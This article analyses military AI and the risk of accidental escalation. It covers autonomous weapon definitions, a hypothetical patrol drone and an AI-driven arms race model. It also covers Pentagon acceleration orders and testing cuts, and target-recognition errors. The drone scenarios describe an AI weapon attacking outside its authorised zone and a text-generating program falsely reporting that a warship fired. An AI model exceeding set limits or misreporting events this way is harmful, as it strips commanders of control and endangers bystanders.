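# Miscalculation risk in an AI arms race: military AI that misreads situations or acts outside human control

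## What counts as miscalculation by a military AI system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, steer drones and missiles, sort intelligence and draft plans. Miscalculation risk is the danger that one of these systems causes an attack, or a wider conflict, that the people in charge did not want, or would not have wanted had they known the facts. "Miscalculation" usually describes leaders misjudging a rival's strength or intentions. With military AI, part of the faulty judgement comes from software, which can misread a situation or act outside the limits its operators set.

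States are competing over military AI. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump told US agencies to speed up their use of AI and set the goal of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He also directed them to make sure the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. Much of the debate about miscalculation is over whether a government in a race can adopt AI quickly and still keep it reliable and controllable.

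### Autonomous weapons, decision support and human control

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense's definition is nearly the same. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and its glossary defines an operator as a person.

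These definitions date from January 2023, and a newer text may draw the lines elsewhere. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, which put the deadline in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. While the Pentagon was working on the update, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the existing categories but keeping their structure. The wording has practical consequences. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after it refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Such a dispute is hard to follow or settle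 if the parties mean different things by "fully autonomous".

Autonomous weapons are older than the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters from the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition. The Harpy looks for one kind of signal, which is a simpler task than newer weapons have. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence has described as autonomous. It can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets even without a radio link to an operator.

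A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends actions to people who make the decision themselves. The US military uses one called the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and other data, and marks possible targets for staff to review. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, so on a plain reading it does not cover a stand-alone program of this kind. It does apply if a manufacturer builds the same function into a weapon, so that the weapon points out possible targets to its operator. Just Security cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after anyone aims and fires a weapon, and doubts that definitions centred on the weapon will keep up with such uses.

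People who write about human control usually distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve each attack, and a human on the loop, who can stop a system that otherwise acts on its own. The Pentagon calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it may attack only targets its operator has selected. It calls a weapon "operator-supervised" if it selects its own targets but its operator can intervene and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security matches the first category to a human in the loop and the second to a human on the loop.

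The match is only rough, because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and let the weapon choose the tank. The Pentagon does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, corrected that belief about the original directive, and the 2023 text contains no such requirement either. The Pentagon does require a design that lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has formally defined that phrase, and US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

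The same machine can move between these categories without any change to its hardware. The US manufacturer Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive explained in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts a person in the loop. A 2021 United Nations report described forces in Libya using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, with no data link to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had worked autonomously, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this. Experts with time and a written report cannot agree on who or what selected a target, so a rival commander watching a drone approach is unlikely to know.

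### Four ways a patrol can end in an attack

Suppose a state flies an armed drone along a disputed sea border. The drone's commander has authorised it to attack only foreign warships inside a marked zone on the home side of the border.

The simplest way for the patrol to end in violence is for the commander to order it. A foreign warship appears on the screen, the commander tells the drone to attack it, and the drone does. The commander intended to attack this target, and the drone worked properly. The order may be reckless or illegal, and it may start a war, but no AI system miscalculated, so this case serves only as a comparison.

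If a fishing boat drifts into the zone at dusk and the drone's software labels it a warship, the drone will attack it, even though nobody intended to harm a fishing crew. This is a misreading because the drone stayed in its zone and followed the commander's rule to attack warships, but misidentified the boat.

On another day the drone picks up a real warship inside the zone, follows it over the border because of a software fault, and attacks it in the neighbour's waters. The drone has identified its target correctly, but the commander intended attacks on such warships only on the home side, so nobody authorised this one. The drone has acted outside set limits, as it would if it kept attacking after a recall order. Better target recognition would not have prevented this, so the hazard needs separate treatment.

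In the case of the false report, an officer orders the attack and the drone never fires on its own. A text-generating program at headquarters summarizes the day's sensor data and wrongly states that a foreign warship has fired on the drone. The officer believes the summary and orders a strike on the ship. The officer intended to hit that ship but did not intend to fire the first shot.

The Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. The misread fishing boat clearly fits this definition, and so does the attack across the border, since the commander had ruled out targets there. The strike that follows the false report does not fit, at least on a literal reading, because the officer hit the intended ship. Measuring the danger of military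 AI by counting unintended engagements would therefore leave out errors that pass through a human decision, which may be the more common kind wherever armies use AI mainly to advise.

The misread boat and the border crossing are both unintended engagements, but they also break different rules. The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match its operators' intentions, or else to break off or ask for new instructions. The drone that crossed the border violated that rule, while the drone that sank the fishing boat stayed within its time and area. The definitions in the White House memorandum allow a similar distinction. A drone that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship at dusk lacks "robustness", which means that a system keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended operating conditions. When a drone heads across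 the border, its commander needs "controllability", which means that people can monitor and correct the system.

Some events will fit both categories. If an enemy jams or falsifies satellite navigation signals, a drone may cross the border while its software places it inside the zone. The drone has then misread its position and, as a result, left its limits. It makes sense to classify such an event by what the operators authorised. They did not permit an attack there, so the drone acted outside set limits, and the misreading is the cause. The Pentagon's definition of "failure" is wide enough for either description, since it covers human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

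It is harder to judge whether a system is "acting outside set limits" when its operators never defined those limits clearly. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which a reconnaissance aircraft had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The 2023 directive does not settle how tightly an operator must define a target group, so it is unclear whether the drones would exceed their authority by hunting for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. Similarly, if a commander tells a drone to attack "warships near the border", the order is too vague to establish whether the drone exceeded it, and an inquiry could reasonably blame either the machine or the order.

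### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Whether one sunken boat leads to a war depends largely on how the neighbour responds. The vocabulary for describing this kind of escalation comes from the Cold War, when officials feared from the 1950s onwards that a conventional skirmish could turn into a nuclear exchange. The strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from low-level violence at the bottom to nuclear attacks on civilians at the top. The ladder is useful but a little too orderly, because states can skip rungs, climb down, or disagree about which rung they are on.

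Disagreement of that sort was the concern of Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose work on inadvertent escalation Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, applied to AI. Posen identified three main causes:

- The security dilemma: steps that one state takes to protect itself make another state less secure. The patrol drone is a guard to the state that flies it and an armed threat to the fishing port across the water.
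- The fog of war, meaning the confusion and missing information of any conflict. In a shorter essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Johnson adds that the fog makes operations harder to control, blurs the difference between defensive and offensive moves, and feeds the fear of a surprise attack.
- Offensive strategy and doctrine. Forces that plan to win by striking hard and early are likely to do things that an opponent finds alarming, whatever their political leaders want.

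Johnson uses the definition of escalation from a later study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. Because only one participant has to consider it significant, a state can escalate by crossing a threshold it did not know existed.

Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental, depending on what the escalating side chose and what it foresaw. In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a threshold to gain an advantage, show resolve, test its opponent or avoid defeat. In inadvertent escalation, one side chooses an act it considers harmless, or at least acceptable, and fails to foresee that its opponent will regard it as a serious step. Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody chose. Johnson links it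 with incorrect or unauthorised use, which closely match the misread fishing boat and the attack across the border.

| Event | Kind of escalation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The commander orders an attack | Deliberate | The commander chose the attack and knew how seriously the neighbour would take it |
| The drone misreads a fishing boat | Accidental | Nobody chose to attack a fishing boat |
| The drone attacks across the border | Accidental | Nobody authorised an attack in that place |
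| An officer acts on a false report | Usually inadvertent | The officer chose the strike as a reply, and the neighbour sees an unprovoked attack |

Two of these entries depend on what the commander believed. The ordered attack is deliberate escalation only if the commander knows that it crosses a threshold. If the commander wrongly expects the neighbour to tolerate the loss of one ship, the escalation is inadvertent, even though the drone worked perfectly.

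The false report is the hardest of the four to classify. If the officer thinks the shooting has already begun and sees the strike as matching the other side's move, the escalation is inadvertent. But the officer may also decide to go further and sink three ships in answer to one supposed shot, which is deliberate escalation based on a false belief. Johnson makes the same point about nuclear weapons, arguing that the line between intended and unintended use blurs when a leader deliberately uses them because of a false alarm. If a third party had planted the false information to set the two neighbours against each other, scholars would call the result catalytic escalation.

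All these labels describe the attacker's side of the event. The neighbour sees a burning boat and a drone flying home, and has to guess why the attack happened. Its government may hear that a machine made an error, but a state that had ordered the attack would have good reason to say the same. How far the fighting then spreads depends more on what the neighbour believes, and how much time it has to find out what happened, than on what the first commander intended.

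## Does competition push states to field AI weapons too early?

More testing might have caught the faults behind the patrol drone's two unintended attacks, one on a fishing boat it misread and one across the border. But another year of testing delays a navy's drone by a year, and a rival may use that time to get ahead. People who worry about a race in military AI expect governments to choose speed over testing too often.

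### How rivalry could shorten testing

Suppose both neighbours on the disputed sea border are building patrol drones, and neither knows how far along the other is. Each has reason to fear falling behind, because an opponent whose machines react faster may win any clash at sea. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors let machines decide and the machines turned out to be faster, even if they decided badly. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, calls this a classic security dilemma, because each state that automates to keep up gives the other a reason to automate further. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the pressure to automate is greater for a state that doubts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

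A government in a hurry can cut testing more easily than most other work, because tests come late in a project, when the delivery date is close, and a drone put through only half its trials looks the same as one that passed them all. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow pattern called a vortex ring state but, under schedule pressure, carried out only 33. In April 2000, a vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager later admitted that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

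No foreign rival set that deadline. The Osprey case is good evidence that a tight schedule can cut testing short and that people can die as a result, but it doesn't show whether competition between states tightens schedules in the same way.

The harm from an accident also falls partly on other people. A government that fields its drone early gets the whole benefit of doing so. If the drone sinks a fishing boat, the crew and the neighbouring state bear much of the loss, and if the fighting spreads, so do countries that had no part in the dispute. A government that counts only its own gains and losses will test less than one that counts everybody's. It also gets little credit for patience, because its rival cannot see how thoroughly it tests. Both governments can therefore field their drones too early and still wish that both had waited.

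### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this kind of reasoning into a small mathematical model of companies or countries racing to build the first very powerful AI. They wrote that the model can also apply to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team in the model has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s*, its own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

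A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and full enmity both start at 80% safety, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each then has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. Winning is worth 0.8 to that team and losing is worth nothing, so the extra chance is worth 0.008. The cut also makes its project one point riskier in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected value by 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so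 the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same.

The teams stop cutting when safety reaches 50%, where the gain and the loss from a further cut are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%. Since both teams cut equally, neither has improved its odds of winning, and each has halved its expected payoff, from 0.5 under complete safety to 0.25.

In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability, safety settles at μ/(*en*) for *n* teams, or at 1 if that figure is higher. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 20% and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. What the teams know also makes a difference. Putting two teams and μ = 1 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

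| What each team knows | Full enmity (*e* = 1) | Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity makes every case safer, which is one reason to expect trust-building and treaty talks to help. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities raises the risk of disaster. Suppose both teams know that their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.5. The stronger team will win, but it has to keep its precautions low enough that the weaker team gains nothing by undercutting it. At full enmity, its safety level can be only 0.2, the size of its lead, so the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.6 would lower that to 40%, so races are more dangerous when the teams are closely matched.

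The model covers only information about capability, so its result is not an argument against all openness between rivals. Showing each other how carefully they test would reassure worried rivals, and the model does not cover the effects of that kind of openness.

The percentages are not forecasts for any real weapon, and Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, teams have exact information about capability or none, and they go straight to the equilibrium. The model also excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. It has larger gaps when applied to military use. Armed forces field many systems, watch some of them fail, and repair or withdraw them, rather than running a single race with one finish line. Most failures are also far smaller than a disaster that wipes out the value of winning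 for everyone.

The model's most serious gap is that safety only ever slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that teams will need at least some safety to be effective in the real world. This is often true of weapons. Fixing poor target recognition found in testing makes the patrol drone less dangerous to fishing crews and better at finding warships. The model fits best where precautions bring the owner little military benefit, as with checks for rare errors that would mostly harm other people.

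### Is it an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that military AI competition was not an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormal, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more rival countries, driven by their competition. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes reaching 20% to 25%. Scharre cited an estimate that the US military spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, roughly 0.7% of its budget. He also argued that AI spending is hard to count because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

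In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and logistics in contested areas, and $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as drones that fly alongside crewed jets. The previous year's request was $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). If the categories are comparable, the new total of more than $74 billion is about four and a half times the previous year's. Most of the money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. The whole defence request is $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the current year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones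 in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

The $54.6 billion is still only a request, however, and just $1 billion of it is in the Pentagon's base budget, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The rest depends largely on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, reported that by June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, was discussing giving up some expensive traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones if reconciliation failed. In mid-October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*.

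Overall US defence spending is also less unusual than the drone request suggests. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the committee's recommendation the largest annual defence investment in US history in real terms, but adds that it equals 3.22% of national income, well below the Cold War average.

Scharre's objection about spending is therefore weaker than it was, at least on the American side, and would be weaker still if Congress approved the full request. But an arms race under Wallace's definition requires a second country. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2% in 2025, which is under his threshold, and the published total does not show how much went to AI. Russia's spending has risen for a different reason, the war in Ukraine. It therefore remains doubtful that this is an arms race in Wallace's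 sense. Drone budgets are also a poor measure of AI spending, since a cheap drone may contain very little AI.

Scharre thinks states that merely believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing and field accident-prone systems, so whether the competition is really an arms race matters less than it may seem. He advised governments not to talk about an "AI arms race" because such talk may encourage other states to take shortcuts. Hegseth has since used that phrase in a written order.

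### The Pentagon's orders to move faster

The order is a memo of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It set out an AI strategy for the whole US military, often called the AI Acceleration Strategy. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

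AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behavior matches what its makers or users want. Hegseth did not define the word, and officials also use it for agreement between offices, but the technical meaning fits a strategy about AI models better. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* also reads it that way, and reports that the US Navy has repeated the trade-off in its own strategy. On that reading, Hegseth has told the armed forces to risk fielding a system that does not quite do what they want rather than risk getting it late.

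Hegseth ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list that includes data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing rules among the obstacles. Read literally, though, the order could mean removing whatever gets in the way of testing.

Other parts of the memo are clearer:

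- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is not a statute, so its testing rules may be open to waiver. The memo does not settle the point.
- Suppliers must make it possible to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and the department will treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models.
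- Leading projects must report on how quickly they deploy. They include one for AI agents that would support everything from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack.

The memo does not order anyone to field a weapon that has failed its tests, and it promises continuous experiments in the field, which are a form of testing. The incentives still favor early deployment, because an official whose monthly report measures speed has a clearer reason to deploy quickly than to wait.

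The Pentagon had already reduced its independent check on weapons testing. The armed services run most tests, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees them and reports to the secretary and to Congress. Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025). He wrote that redundant functions were hindering the rapid deployment of the best systems, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

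The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee 173 weapon programmes. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, some in unfamiliar fields, and that the loss of expertise made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

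A critical letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) cites further figures from the audit. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the list of programmes under oversight shrank from 265 to the current 173. Oversight is thinnest for projects on the Pentagon's fast-track purchasing route. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such projects, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to watch more of them, according to Scanlon (2026) in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. By the end of July the office had also removed its public annual reports from its website, prompting questions from Congress that Terrill (2026) describes in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

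The cuts may have done less harm than the critics fear. Former officials told Defense One that a smaller office might give poorer second opinions without affecting safety (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025). Defense One also counted only 94 staff before the cuts, so the reduction looks smaller than it does when measured from the number of authorised posts.

In the newest step, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to speed up the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. The command does not exist yet. The Pentagon needs legislation from Congress and aims to launch it on 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will prepare for it. Hegseth promised "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history", as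 Weeks (2026) reported for the anti-war site Antiwar.com in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*.

Project Agincourt's leaders wrote in an open letter that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". But they will judge success by how fast troops with a problem receive a working solution that the military can produce at scale, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A drone that works on most days can do well by this measure even if it behaves badly on rare occasions.

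The haste is well documented. Hegseth ordered it in writing, told officials to accept the risks, and cut the staff who check the tests. Its causes and effects are mostly inferred. Rivalry is clearly one motive for the AI strategy, since the memo refers to adversaries and a race throughout. The cuts to the testing office came seven months earlier, applied to weapons of every kind, and were also motivated by savings and a dislike of bureaucracy. The staff who spoke to the auditors described a higher risk of faulty weapons reaching troops, which does not show that an AI weapon has failed because somebody skipped a test.

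### China and Russia

Much less is public about how carefully China and Russia test. Neither publishes audits like the GAO's, so we can infer little from a lack of evidence that they rush testing.

China is buying AI for many military uses. Researchers at Georgetown University reviewed thousands of public procurement requests from the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. The Decoder reports that they found the Chinese military trying out AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, ship tracking, cyber defence, disinformation, and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. The requests show the breadth of China's ambitions, but not whether finished systems had to pass hard tests or whether any unit uses them.

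The clearest sign of haste in Russia is its use of the V2U, a drone that can reportedly choose targets without an operator. Scharre expects the temptation to cut corners to be strongest in wartime, which applies more to Russia than to either of its rivals. But a country at war can also see a weapon fail and change it within days, and it is not publicly known how much the V2U was tested before Russia used it. Scharre also points out that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones, which suggests a greater tolerance for accidents but is only indirect evidence about AI.

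American officials have often filled these gaps with pessimistic guesses. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a US advisory body, predicted that Russia and China would probably field AI systems that had been tested less rigorously than American ones. The prediction may be right, but it is one competitor's inference about the others, and it can feed the race. A Pentagon official who believes that China skips tests will find it harder to defend a long test programme at home. A Chinese official who reads Hegseth's memo could draw the same conclusion about the United States, and would have better documentary evidence for it.

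Chinese writers and officials have their own worries. Some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for people to make the decisions. Scharre cites an early article on such themes, written by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College in 2016. The idea can be a warning or a goal, since a general who expects such a battlefield may want to reach that point first.

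In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), the American analyst Gregory Allen reported that some Chinese officials he had spoken with worried that AI would make misperceptions and unintended escalation more likely, because states had no agreed norms for using it. One official thought AI systems would lower the threshold for military action, since an attacker would risk fewer lives.

China's government said something similar in a 2021 position paper on military AI for a United Nations meeting. It urged states to avoid seeking absolute military advantage and to prevent strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts. A diplomatic paper is weak evidence of what an army does, and this one served the government's interest in restraining the United States. The private conversations are slightly stronger evidence, though they are now seven years old and come from only a few people.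 Together, the paper and the conversations make it hard to argue that Beijing does not see the danger. They do not show that it tests AI weapons for longer as a result. In the race model, both teams cut their precautions even though they know a disaster is possible.

### The case against expecting premature weapons

One reason to doubt the argument is that commanders dislike unreliable weapons, which might attack their own troops. Scharre himself accepts that armed forces want systems they can trust and control, and notes that they often pay for sturdier equipment than civilians use, even when it is heavier or harder to operate.

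This works best for faults that show up quickly and hurt the drone's own side. A commander will soon notice drones that crash on launch. But a drone that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship once in several thousand patrols may seem reliable until it makes that mistake, and the victims will be foreigners. Militaries also tolerate many accidents. More than 5,000 US service members died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32% of all deaths in the force, and Scharre describes this as business as usual. The people in charge also don't always know what risk they are accepting. Nobody at the Pentagon could have known in advance that 30 people would die during the Osprey's development, so nobody decided that the aircraft was worth that many lives.

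Military bureaucracy, which has a reputation for moving slowly, is not much of a safeguard either, because a programme can be late overall and still rush the part that matters for safety. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from an idea to its first operational deployment, but it went into production before its first test flight.

The more persuasive reply is that cheap drones already threaten troops and bases, and a force without good counter-drone systems will lose people while it waits to perfect them. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney of the US Space Force, who helped present the 2027 budget, told reporters that drones and the defences against them now change within weeks, according to DefenseScoop. A three-year test programme may therefore certify a drone that the enemy learned to jam two years earlier. Hegseth drew a similar lesson from Ukraine, where he thinks the ability to adapt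 has mattered more than any one type of drone. Some of the gains are also in dull, fairly safe work, such as a submarine planning task that a US Navy program reportedly cut from 160 hours to ten minutes.

These are good reasons to shorten tests that take too long. They are strongest for defences against drones, where people die during delays and a mistake is less likely to start a war. They are weaker for a drone on a disputed border in peacetime, where nobody is dying for lack of it and one wrong attack could do great harm. Field trials also cannot fully replace other tests there, because a unit that uses a drone every day will find its common faults within weeks but will rarely meet a crisis with a nervous neighbour, a jammed signal and a fishing fleet in the way.

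Militaries can sometimes test weapons carefully and still field them quickly. In December 2025 the GAO advised the Pentagon to involve testers early and to test in quick, repeated rounds, an approach it considers essential to delivering useful weapons on time. By 12 August 2026, the Pentagon and the armed services had addressed none of the GAO's 13 recommendations, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office.

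## How do AI systems misread a battlefield?

Hurried tests are most likely to miss faults that appear only in unusual conditions. Target recognition has many such faults because a system goes through several processing steps before it assigns a label such as "warship", and war can disrupt each step.

### From sensor to label

A patrol drone's radar first picks up a fishing boat as an echo. Software then has to separate the echoes of real objects from noise, such as reflections from waves. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar research, calls this step detection and distinguishes it from classification, which identifies the object. A very sensitive detector will report waves as ships, while one that ignores waves will also miss small boats. Jamming adds more noise, and electromagnetic interference can do the same even when no enemy is involved. In 2003,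 such interference made a nonexistent missile appear on the screens of an American air-defence unit.

Next, the software links successive echoes into a track, a record of one object's position, speed and heading. If two boats pass close together, it may swap their tracks. If the radar loses a boat for a few seconds, the software may open a new track and drop what it had established about that boat. Forces also share tracks over data links, so a ship and an aircraft may report the same boat in slightly different places, and a computer has to determine that both reports refer to one boat.

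Classification usually relies on a neural network, a program whose settings come from training on labelled examples. The network gives the boat a label and a confidence score. Many networks split 100% among the labels they have, so one with only the labels warship, freighter and tanker might score a fishing boat as 85% warship because it looks even less like the other two. Because the score only compares the available labels, it is a good guide to the chance of being right only if testers have checked it in the conditions where the drone will fly. An 85% score that was accurate in clear daylight may be much less reliable at dusk.

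Finally, the software ranks the track as a threat by combining the label with the object's speed, heading and distance, and with databases and radio replies. Air defences use a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the defender sends a coded query and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with the right code. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with a broken transponder. Outdated databases also cause errors. If the neighbour's navy sold an old patrol boat to a fishing company last year but the database still lists it as a warship, the software will recognise the boat correctly and still wrongly rate it as a threat.

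Operators see little of this doubt. On the Patriot, a US air-defence system, the computers' conclusions appear as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The icon for an incoming missile may be based on a clear radar picture and a correct library, or on a weak echo and a missing reply.

### Unfamiliar places and missing examples

Many classification errors come from distribution shift, a difference between a system's training data and the conditions in which it is used. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Changes in weather, image quality and setting can also cause this shift, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026).

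In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a neural network to tell apart 40 models of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and in any weather. The training images came from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. Shaya then tested the network on new images from those scenes and on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. To find out how much the network relied on the vehicle and how much on the background, he repeated the experiment with the background blacked out, and again with the vehicle blacked out.

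| What the images showed | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and background | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In familiar scenes, the network could identify most vehicles without seeing them, because the ground around a vehicle indicated which model it was. Guessing among the 40 models would be right 2.5% of the time. In new scenes, the ground was misleading, and hiding it raised accuracy by eight percentage points.

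An ordinary test would not have revealed this. The same type of network scored 99.1% on MSTAR, an older benchmark with ten military vehicles, and still scored 73.3% after Shaya blanked out the middle of each image, where the vehicle was. A newer model called SARATR-X, which had already trained on about 180,000 radar images, depended on the background even more and got only 16.8% right in the new scenes.

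Accuracy also fell as the gap between the radar's viewing angle and the nearest training images grew, averaging 57% at 15 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Armed forces try to close such gaps by collecting reference images, but Shaya found that a partly complete library can reduce accuracy further for the vehicles still missing images. With a 45-degree gap for every vehicle, accuracy was 22.4%. When most vehicles had images from the right angle and a few did not, accuracy for those few fell to 9.0%, and the network mislabelled most of their images as vehicles it had been trained on from that angle. A military equivalent would be a civilian lorry identified as a missile launcher because the library has overhead images of the launcher but not of the lorry.

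These were public images of civilian vehicles, and armed forces with secret data and purpose-built software may do much better. But the data they need is also harder to collect. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) notes that military datasets are often small and sensitive, and that public sources offer little variety. A navy can photograph its own ships from every side in every season, but it can't arrange to photograph a rival's ships that way.

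Developers fill gaps in their training data with synthetic images, which are now quick to produce. A radar simulator called Salsa can generate 21,600 of them in under ten minutes on one graphics card, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026). But the same paper explains that quantity is not enough, because a slow, accurate simulator covers only part of the variety in real measurements, and a fast, oversimplified one may produce images that do not resemble them. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) states that recognition models trained on synthetic images do not generalise well to real ones, and tries mixing the output of two simulators to improve this. Synthetic images have worked better as a supplement to real ones, with earlier studies finding clear gains in detecting military objects.

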